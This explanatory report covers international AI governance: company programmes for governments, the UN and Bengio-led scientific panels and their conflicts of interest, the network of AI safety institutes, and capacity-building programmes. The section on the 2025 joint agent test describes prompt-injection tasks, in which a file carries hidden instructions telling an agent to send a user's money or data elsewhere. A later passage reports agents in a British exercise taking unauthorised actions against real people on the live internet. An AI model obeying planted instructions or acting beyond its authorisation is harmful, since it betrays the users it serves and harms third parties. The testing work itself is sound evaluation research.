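Officials who struggle to keep up with AI often turn to the people who build it or invest in it. Aaronson and Moreno note that these experts often have a direct interest in how governments regulate AI. AI companies have begun to offer this help through programmes for governments.

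OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offered to help governments build data centres, to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to their languages and public services, to improve security, and to set up funds for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI coordinates the programme with the US government and presented it as a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to lead the programme.

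The four offers are not policy advice as such, but a government negotiating over them has to decide where to keep its data, which models its schools will use and how much electricity to set aside. OpenAI knows far more about these questions than most ministries do, and it benefits if the government buys more computing power or subscriptions. Ministers can at least see that OpenAI is a seller, whereas a commercial interest is harder to see when similar advice comes from a charity.

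In early 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year agreement with Anthropic. Harris (2026), in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?*, reports that Anthropic will provide AI tools, access for developers, and training for public servants and health workers. Rwanda is also the first country in Horizon1000, a $50 million health programme run by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor.

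Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, told Harris that the Anthropic agreement was more about adoption than local capacity. Government programmers will learn to work with Claude, Anthropic's model, and may find it hard to switch later. He would prefer companies to invest in local computing power and in systems that African governments can run themselves. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, saw the agreement as a positive step that gives Rwandan teachers access to some of the latest models, but he urged the government to make sure Anthropic did not misuse its data.

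Both could be right. Programmers who learn to use one company's model can mostly apply those skills to another's, so the training ties the country to one supplier less than Alayande suggests. Moving a hospital's records and software to a new supplier is much harder, judging by Rwanda's experience with Oracle. Dealing with both Anthropic and OpenAI should strengthen the government's position, as long as it doesn't build its health system around one and its schools around the other.

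There is no evidence yet that either company gave Rwanda bad advice. It would be hard to find out whether either did, because the details of the Anthropic agreement were not public when Harris wrote in March 2026. Anthropic did not answer her request for comment.

### What the advisers disclose

GIZ is the most open of these advisers about how it works. Its playbook names the contractor in Ghana and describes each stage of the drafting, but it doesn't disclose the fees. Ghana's strategy was still unpublished in early 2025, so Ghanaians could read about how it was drafted but couldn't read the strategy. Rwanda's government published its final policy, so anyone can check the policy's promises against what followed.

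The Tony Blair Institute publishes accounts and many of its policy papers, but not its confidential work for governments. The Ethiopian draft became known only because reporters saw a copy. Kemmerer's clients did not know about his retainer from Dillon, Read, whereas any minister can now look up who funds the institute. But ministers cannot easily find out what the institute told a neighbouring government, or whether that government later bought from Oracle.

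The documents about Blair's meetings with Kyle came from the British government because freedom of information law covers public bodies but not private institutes such as Blair's.

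## International scientific panels on AI safety

The Tony Blair Institute usually advises governments one at a time and in confidence. Two scientific panels instead publish advice for all governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026 and elected Bengio as one of its two chairs. Both summarise existing research and, unlike AI safety institutes, do not test models themselves. Their rules forbid them to tell governments what policies to adopt.

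### The report that began at Bletchley

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and led 28 countries and the European Union in launching a shared scientific report on advanced AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The report followed the example of climate change, where governments had found it easier to negotiate once they had a common account of the facts.

The report's mandate came from the summit, although some papers describe the report as a product of the international network of AI safety institutes. According to the UK government (2025), Britain commissioned Bengio, and Britain's institute hosts the secretariat until governments agree on a permanent international home.

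The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair picks the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. Each country that attended the summit nominates one member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, so a government cannot force the removal of text. Members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

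Most nominees on the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* were officials or academics. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer. Rwanda nominated Crystal Rugege, who runs the Kigali centre that helped write the country's AI policy.

The rules contain little on conflicts of interest. Under them, reports should be transparent about contributors' interests, but the rules do not specify what a writer must declare, who checks it or when a writer should withdraw. They do not mention company jobs, shares, research grants or government posts.

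### Bengio's other roles

In *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), Peter Kahl shows how little the public can find out about how Britain handled the chair's interests. In April 2025 the government said it would award a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Mila would employ researchers and writers for the report. British law required the government to assess any conflicts of interest first. The government confirmed that it had, but when a member of the House of Lords asked for at least a summary of the assessment, the minister did not say whether the government would publish one.

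In July 2025 Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the British institute that hosts his report's secretariat. The fund later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded, for a project he leads. The government told the Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about which interests the board's members had declared.

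Kahl does not accuse Bengio of anything, and the grant was public and went to LawZero, not to him personally. But LawZero gains if governments take the dangers of AI seriously, and Bengio advises governments on how serious those dangers are. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias (a strongly held point of view). A panel can balance a point of view, such as Bengio's long-standing concern about AI, by including people who disagree, but someone with an interest, such as the grant, would usually declare it and, where necessary, step aside.

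### How the UN chose its members

The UN General Assembly set up the UN panel in August 2025 with the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not deal with military AI. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list of 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. The Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

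The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it saw a potential conflict of interest in the Russian nominee's senior post at a state-owned bank. It could not reject him alone because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole.

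### Members with company ties

Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* confirm his count, and they mention business ties for at least seven others:

| Member | Country | Company tie |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya |
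| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads research at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Managing director at Sberbank |
| Román Orús | Spain | Co-founder of Multiverse Computing, where he still works |
| Tuka Alhanai | United Arab Emirates | Founding partner of Ghamut |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | Chief executive of CoastGIS |
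| Vukosi Marivate | South Africa | Co-founder of Lelapa AI |
| Piotr Sankowski | Poland | Co-founder of MIM Solutions |
| Jian Wang | China | Founder of Alibaba Cloud, now head of a research laboratory |

That makes 11 of the 40, though some of these firms are small and a founder may no longer own shares. The biographies do not cover shareholdings or research funding, so the number with some financial interest in AI could well be higher.

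The nationality limit did not keep employees of American companies off the panel. The four members who work for American companies count towards the limits for Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, and the two American members are both university professors.

### What UN panel members must disclose

In June 2025 a draft resolution from the United Nations (2025) encouraged candidates to disclose their "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The final text leaves out those three adjectives but requires disclosure, before and after appointment, of financial, professional and personal interests that may affect a member's impartiality. That is broad enough to include a job at Microsoft, shares in a chip maker or a research grant from Google, although the resolution names none of these.

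It should also cover national posts. Yutaka Matsuo, the Japanese member, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's AI ethics commission. Like all UN experts on mission, members promise not to take instructions from any government or other outside source.

The resolution does not say who should review the declarations or when a member must withdraw from a discussion. Kahl reports that the UN assessed candidates' interests before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. But the panel had not published any member's declaration by the time of its first report, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Readers therefore could not tell whether the member from Google DeepMind had helped write about Google's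 models.

Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. The European Union (2025) goes further, saying that members of the scientific panel that advises on its AI law should be independent of any company that provides AI systems. The four employees of American technology companies, at least, could not meet that standard.

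A ban like the EU's would also deprive the UN panel of some of the few people with inside knowledge of how companies build frontier AI. Publishing the declarations would do the panel much less harm.

The panel's funding raises similar questions. Guterres's office had to raise the money largely from donors. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not give the amounts or any conditions. In September 2026 Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that anyone changed the panel's findings, but the panel could answer the charge more easily if it had already published the details of its funding.

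### Representation or merit

Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some role in guiding the panel's administration. Rich countries fiercely opposed anything that might let governments influence the panel.

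The developing countries had a good argument. Most governments cannot assess frontier AI for themselves, so they have to rely on a panel for much of what they know about it. They are more likely to trust the panel if some of its members know their circumstances. Those members may also notice problems that others miss, such as a model that works badly in a language few AI researchers speak.

The case for choosing members primarily on merit is that a finding about AI is right or wrong regardless of the researcher's nationality. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, yet each country can have only two members. Such a strict limit will exclude some outstanding researchers. Experts chosen by governments may also feel obliged to defend those governments.

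The UN says it assessed applicants on merit and then balanced the list by region, gender and discipline. With about 65 applicants for each place, it could probably find strong candidates in every region, so balancing the list may not have reduced the panel's expertise much. This is hard to check because the published criteria do not show how the reviewers weighed expertise against nationality. The Inquirer reported that the American delegate complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

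Nationality is also only a rough guide to whose experience a member brings. Of the eight African members, four hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, and a fifth works for Microsoft. Eight of the panel's members hold posts at American universities, though only two count as American. A Senegalese professor at Princeton may know Senegal well, but she does not speak for it, just as the Chileans who trained in Chicago did not speak for Chile.

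Bengio's report deals with the problem by letting governments comment while a scientist decides. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar arrangement for the UN, in which experts would draft the report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. The General Assembly did not adopt the proposal, and left the panel to work out most of its own procedures. On the climate panel, governments agree the rules on conflicts of interest and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This gives governments a stake in the result, but it is slow. A climate assessment takes six or seven years, and a report on AI would be badly out of date by then.

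### The first UN report and its critics

The UN panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It presented the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, has no power to make rules.

The report estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. It finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act on a danger by the time governments have good evidence of it. In September the panel followed up with a brief on the risk of losing control of AI agents, which are systems that plan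 and act with little supervision.

Tucker and colleagues object that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers much less of the harm existing systems do, especially to already disadvantaged people. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and that the panel never explains how it chose its priorities. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.

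The critics are right about the missing explanation, but they overstate the imbalance. Three of the report's eight main findings concern advanced capabilities, frontier developers and AI agents. Another three concern unequal access to AI and what countries need to benefit from it, and the last two cover misinformation and human rights. The summary of risks starts with child sexual abuse material and deepfakes, and covers catastrophic risks later. The charge of imbalance would fit Bengio's other report better, because its mandate is limited to the safety of advanced AI.

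A stronger objection is that the panel relies heavily on data from developers and people close to them, as Tucker and colleagues find, even though the panel itself warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Often there may be no other data, but the panel could still have marked which claims depend on a company's own tests.

The report also says that it presents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot see who disagreed or about what, although the panel's task includes documenting scientific disagreement. Government nominees to Bengio's report, by contrast, can ask for a footnote to record disagreement.

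In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio criticises the definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He thinks that it hides the people who design and train these systems, and that governments may copy it into their policies. But he also quotes a passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, so the panel does not entirely ignore those people.

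A government that doubts one of the two reports cannot get a fully independent second opinion from the other. Bengio has chaired both bodies. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, is a member of the UN panel and was India's nominee to advise on Bengio's report. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee for the same role. Governments in the 1920s also found that the advisers everyone trusted came from a small circle.

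### What governments have done with the reports

Governments have mostly publicised the reports. Members of Bengio's advisory panel are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) presents the first full report to Australians. The second came out on 3 February 2026, with guidance from 100 experts in 30 countries. Lord Tarassenko cited it in the House of Lords the same day, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

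This shows that officials and legislators know about the reports, but not that the reports have changed any policy, since a minister who cites one may have already made up her mind. Historians could count how many of Kemmerer's draft laws a country passed, but they can't do the same for a panel that makes no recommendations.

Governments have some power over both bodies. Britain appoints the chair of Bengio's report and pays for its secretariat, while other countries can only comment or stop taking part. The UN panel's first full report is due in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in New York. The General Assembly can then reconsider the panel's terms of reference when it reviews its wider agreement on digital technology.

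## The international network of AI safety institutes

The scientific panels summarise tests run by others, often the developers themselves. Governments set up AI safety institutes to run their own tests. Ten members now coordinate this work through an international network, but they differ greatly in how many experts they have and which models they can test.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced a network of institutes. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the American think tank CSIS, lists the initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy also signed the Seoul statement but did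 not join. Neither China nor India is a member.

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out plans in four areas:

- Research: study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and share the most relevant results.
- Testing: work towards common ways of testing, possibly through joint exercises and by sharing results from members' own tests.
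- Guidance: develop shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results.
- Inclusion: share information and technical tools with countries at every level of development.

Each promise to share or guide included "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can share nothing without breaking its promise.

Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024). NIST is the American standards agency that houses the US institute. The United States promised $3.8 million of this for work in countries receiving American aid. The money was to come through USAID, which had paid for Harvard's project in Russia. The Trump administration closed USAID the following year.

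### A network without "safety" in its name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also said that public trust was vital to getting people to adopt AI. In MLex's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, the head of South Korea's institute gave a similar explanation, citing a need to realign the network's priorities.

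These are good reasons to work on measurement, but they do not explain why the network dropped "safety" from its name. Two leading members had already dropped the word from theirs. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. The network's new name probably made it easier for the US government to support, although the British announcement does not mention this.

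In February 2026 the network published a list of points its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they agreed, among other things, that testers should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) explains how to run automated tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. It does not cover how to interpret the results, the only example of shared guidance given in the 2024 mission statement. It also does not cover tests of AI agents, but members plan to work on those next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

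The network still had the same ten members at that point. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany had decided on 8 June to set up its own institute. Governments were also cooperating outside the network. In November, Nichols (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Canada had joined other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral in signing a declaration in Paris that again had "safety" in its title.

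### The 2025 test of AI agents

The network has run at least three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. The third and largest, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and did not name the models.

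Nine of the ten members took part. The United States does not appear on the list, although the cybersecurity tests used software from CAISI.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools to carry them out. Model A was a large, closed model, and Model B was a smaller, open one that anyone could download.

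Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money or private data to someone else. In a third group, the user unknowingly asked for something risky, such as posting a batch of tweets that included a password. An agent passed if it refused the malicious request, ignored the hidden instructions or handled the risky task safely. It also failed if it refused a harmless task, so the pass rate measures usefulness as well as safety.

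These are the results for six of the languages:

| Language | Institute that reported the results | Model A, tasks passed (%) | Model B, tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Canada, for comparison with Farsi | 57 | 24 |
| Farsi | Canada | 47 | 21 |
| French | France | 51 | 35 |
| Hindi | Singapore | 48 | 26 |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 51 | 20 |
| Korean | South Korea | 40 | 20 |

Model A did better in every language. The differences between languages are harder to interpret, because the testers ran each task only once per model. With 156 tasks, chance could easily move a score near 50 per cent by 8 points in either direction. Translation mistakes also broke some of the tools.

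A better score did not always mean a safer agent. The models scored better in Farsi than in English when a harmless request led to hidden instructions. The Canadian team thought this was because the models were less able to follow such instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The institutes also differed in how they graded. Some human graders marked every case as a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. Graders sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm, for example when an agent sent personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. For the same English tasks, Canada reports that Model A passed 57 per cent, while France and South Korea report about 60 per cent.

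Two more AI models graded the agents. On average they disagreed with the human graders on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and they were usually more lenient.

Britain led the cybersecurity work. The British, Australian and EU institutes tested two open models, E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They then changed one setting at a time, and most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. The choice of puzzles mattered far more, with Model E solving about two-thirds of the easier set but only about a tenth of the harder one.

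Some of the failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake ruined four of ten attempts. The researchers found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. They concluded that the tests might have underestimated what the models could do.

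### What Kenya contributes and receives

Kenya is the network's only African member. It sent Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, to the first meeting (KBC, *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* calls the country's recent AI diplomacy "a masterclass in deliberate, strategic positioning" and recommends it to the rest of Africa.

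Kenya's attendance since then is less clear. The Australian Department of Industry listed representatives of the nine other members, but none from Kenya, at the July 2025 meeting of the network's directors in Vancouver. The British accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings list the network's members but not which of them attended.

Judging by the published record, Kenya did more in the agent test than the United States. Its team wrote ten fraud tasks, covering phishing and impersonation, and the tools to go with them. Some tasks referred to M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, which Singapore's team replaced with an Indian one in the Hindi version. The Kenyan team also graded the answers in Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking attempts.

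In return, Kenya learned things that few developers would have told it. Model B failed all 29 openly malicious tasks involving sensitive information in Kiswahili. The AI graders were also much less reliable in Kiswahili than average, disagreeing with the Kenyan graders on 38 and 42 per cent of tasks. This matters because the network's first guide, which is about automated grading, sensibly advises testers to check a sample against human judgement. A Kenyan tester needs Kiswahili speakers to do so, and the Kenyan team recommended investing in them.

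The results were harder to act on. A bank in Nairobi could not tell whether its assistant used Model B, because the institutes had not named the models. Kenya was also still moving towards an AI policy in September 2026, according to *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026).

Later joint work has not always included Kenya. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a further test, which Singapore ran with South Korea alone, of whether agents leak data in office and customer-service work.

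### What the stronger institutes pass on

The stronger institutes mainly share methods. Britain has shared Inspect and Singapore has shared Moonshot, both software packages for running tests. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that Britain and the United States share such software freely, along with testing standards and lessons about running an institute. Under her proposal, they would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities, or test results for models already on sale. By default, they would not share pre-release test results or access to unreleased models with the whole network.

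Her reasons are sound, since a leak could help criminals or reveal a company's secrets. But under this arrangement, Kenya could learn how to test a model and still not know that Britain had found a serious problem in one due for release the following week.

Budgets are difficult to compare. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average institute's budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen. The differences between institutes that matter most here are clearer in the division of work in the agent test. Britain supplied much of the testing and statistical software and led the cybersecurity tests, while Kenya's largest contribution was its knowledge of Kiswahili and of local fraud.

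### The companies' permission

An institute can download and test an open model without asking anyone, but it needs a company's help to test an unreleased one. Britain's institute has had such help. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that the institute tested versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that customers could not buy.

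Thurnherr warns that companies may stop sharing information with an institute that handles it carelessly, unless the law compels them to share. An institute might also fear losing access if it criticises a company too harshly. Kemmerer was in a similar position with American lenders, whose confidence made him valuable to his clients. The AI Safety Fund, a joint venture of leading developers and philanthropists, also promised $1 million for the network's early research plans. This is another tie to the companies whose models the members test, though the sum is small and the fund is independently run.

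Using open models in the cybersecurity tests avoided this problem and let institutes without special access take part. But the researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply to larger closed models.

A legal duty to submit models for testing would strengthen institutes' position. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a law would help most in countries where developers are based or have many customers, so Kenya would have less leverage by itself.

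### The foreign policy of the leading members

The American government is open about its aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will keep advocating for US interests in the network.

American influence on the network's advice is easy to trace. NIST notes that the points agreed after San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide to automated tests. The network's guide then built on that draft. This need not make the guide a bad one, since much of it concerns matters that are as important in Kenya as in the United States, such as having enough test questions and checking that a model has not seen them before. National interests are more likely to affect the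 choice of what to test.

The United States also has other channels for its AI diplomacy. IANS's *AI security* (2026) reports that Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI, manufacturing and economic security, had 24 members by June 2026. Its projects include $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama. If Washington lost interest in the network, the other members could carry on under British coordination but would lose a direct link to the government of the country where most leading developers are based.

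### The case for a small club

A small group with technical staff can move quickly. The network completed three joint tests in less than a year, which would have been difficult if every UN member had needed to approve the plans. Thurnherr points out that shared methods also spare developers conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. But she warns that members who use the same methods may all miss the same problem.

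Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the institutes study the future dangers of frontier models and ignore AI systems already in use in poorer countries. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of such systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years. Their foundation, Eticas, audited a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children to predict which were at risk. It found that the system in practice detected poverty, but nobody released the full report. The gap is real, although Eticas carries out such audits and would benefit if more funders required them.

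The criticism is too sweeping as a description of the network. It relies partly on the emphasis of the International AI Safety Report, which the network did not produce. The 2025 exercise also tested for fraud and data leaks, which are ordinary harms, in languages that many developers neglect. But the tests used simulated tools, and no member went to a Kenyan bank or ministry to examine a system that people there were using.

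The network is better suited to agreeing on how to measure AI than to deciding which harms deserve attention. One African member cannot decide that for the whole continent, and some have already proposed an African institute.

### Who answers for a wrong result

The account of the agent test contains an error that shows how weak the checks are. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In the detailed results, Model E got worse at the hacking puzzles as the temperature rose, while Model F hardly changed. The summary of key findings swaps the two models, as does UK AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*. The error probably did no harm, because the models were anonymous and the advice to find suitable settings for each model before testing it was still correct.

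A similar mistake about a named model could do real damage. The mission statement has no procedure for correcting results or hearing complaints, and each institute answers to its own government. A company that thought a result unfair could complain to ministers or withhold its next model. A Kenyan who lost money to an AI agent that the institutes had wrongly judged safe could complain to officials in Nairobi. Those officials could ask Singapore or London for an explanation but could not impose a penalty.

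Testing can also harm people directly. During a British exercise on 28 July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, targeting real people and organisations. The institute published a detailed account. Members of the British Parliament can question ministers about it, but people in other countries have no representatives who can do so.

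## Training and capacity-building programmes in AI governance

Capacity-building programmes aim to make countries less dependent on others for work such as testing AI systems. In one international test of an AI agent, for example, Kenya's team could judge the agent's answers in Kiswahili, but Singapore led the test and Britain supplied much of the software.

Some capacity-building programmes teach people to use AI, others teach officials to regulate it, and a few help countries test it.

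### Using AI, regulating it and testing it

Robot Laura, an AI system used in Brazilian hospitals, warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. It had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. Nurses who use it need training in how to respond to a warning, and regulators need training in which laws apply and what evidence to demand from the developer. Neither kind of training would show whether the warnings are equally reliable for all patients.

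To find out, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's foundation, Eticas, compared the system's predictions with what happened to patients in 2,874 hospital records. For patients aged 18 to 39, the warnings were right 68 per cent of the time for men but only 39 per cent for women. The system also tended to underestimate the danger to women of that age. The audit required skilled analysts, records from the developer, and funding, which came from the Inter-American Development Bank. A country that wants to test AI needs all three, but a course can supply only the skills.

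### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, runs one of the largest programmes. It helps governments assess how ready they are to use AI in line with its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. According to UNESCO (2025), more than 70 countries are taking part.

According to ITEdgeNews, UNESCO hires national experts to carry out the assessments. They examine a country's laws, society, education and research, economy and infrastructure, and they consult people outside government. In India, Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* reports, more than 600 people took part. The experts then recommend changes. UNESCO gives these examples of what they have found:

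| Country | Problem |
|---|---|
| Chile | Ministries lacked clear coordination on the quality and sharing of data |
| Indonesia | The country spent only 0.2% of national output on research and development |
| Kenya | Internet connectivity was 17% in rural areas and 44% in cities |
| Senegal | Farming and environmental tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly elsewhere |
| South Africa | Only 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a world average of about 44% |

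The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has paid for assessments in 15 countries, Japan in 24 and the European Commission in 18. The funders gain goodwill and some influence over where the work is done. Japan's money, for example, is for Africa and small island states. UNESCO gains more directly, because the assessments spread its recommendation and identify gaps that it then offers to help fill. This gives it a mild conflict of interest, though there is no evidence that it has exaggerated any country's problems.

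The method is better grounded in local conditions than Kemmerer's nearly identical laws for five countries. However, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a way of diagnosing a country's needs, without a fixed scale for comparing policies, so it is harder to tell which governments have made the most progress.

An assessment also doesn't build capacity by itself. A report can count how many South Africans cannot use computers, but it doesn't teach them how. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), which covers UNESCO's work in Bangladesh, argues that readiness depends as much on laws and institutions, which usually take years to change, as on technology.

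The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) carries out similar assessments at governments' request. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 completed assessments, with ten more under way. UNDP points out that governments are already buying AI, so an assessment should look for the risks and dependencies that come with those purchases as well as prepare a country for the future.

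### The UN's search for money

*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, sets out what countries would need to pay for. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

Guterres's report sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable electricity and internet, little expertise and few usable data sets, while those in the highest develop their own advanced models. The report says private investors will rarely earn enough in the poorest countries to justify the risk. It suggests that these countries start with a small amount of local computing power and use cloud services for the rest, with funding from taxes, charity or aid.

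The tiers cover computing power, data, skills, strategies and laws, but do not mention the ability to test an AI system. A country could therefore rise through most of the tiers and still have to rely on a supplier's claims about how well its product works.

In February 2026 Guterres called for a global fund for AI that would aim to raise $3 billion (UN Geneva 2026). Divided equally among the 134 developing countries that negotiate as a bloc at the UN, that would be about $22 million each. He said the fund would benefit everyone, "including the businesses building AI". Those businesses probably would benefit, because countries with more computing power and trained staff are better customers.

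### Offers from China and the United States

China proposed the resolution on AI capacity building that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. That September, it also announced its own plan to hold ten courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) records that China later proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries.

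China gains diplomatic support from training foreign officials in AI, and its companies may gain customers. Huawei, for example, plans to invest $430 million in African data centres. Officials first trained in AI by China may still choose American suppliers, but they will already be familiar with Chinese companies.

The United States has put more emphasis on selling technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to models and applications. The programme's stated aims include spreading American standards and making other countries less dependent on rivals' technology. Such packages can give a country computing power it could not otherwise get, but they are a poor way to teach it to regulate AI, because the exporter has little reason to help customers find faults in its product.

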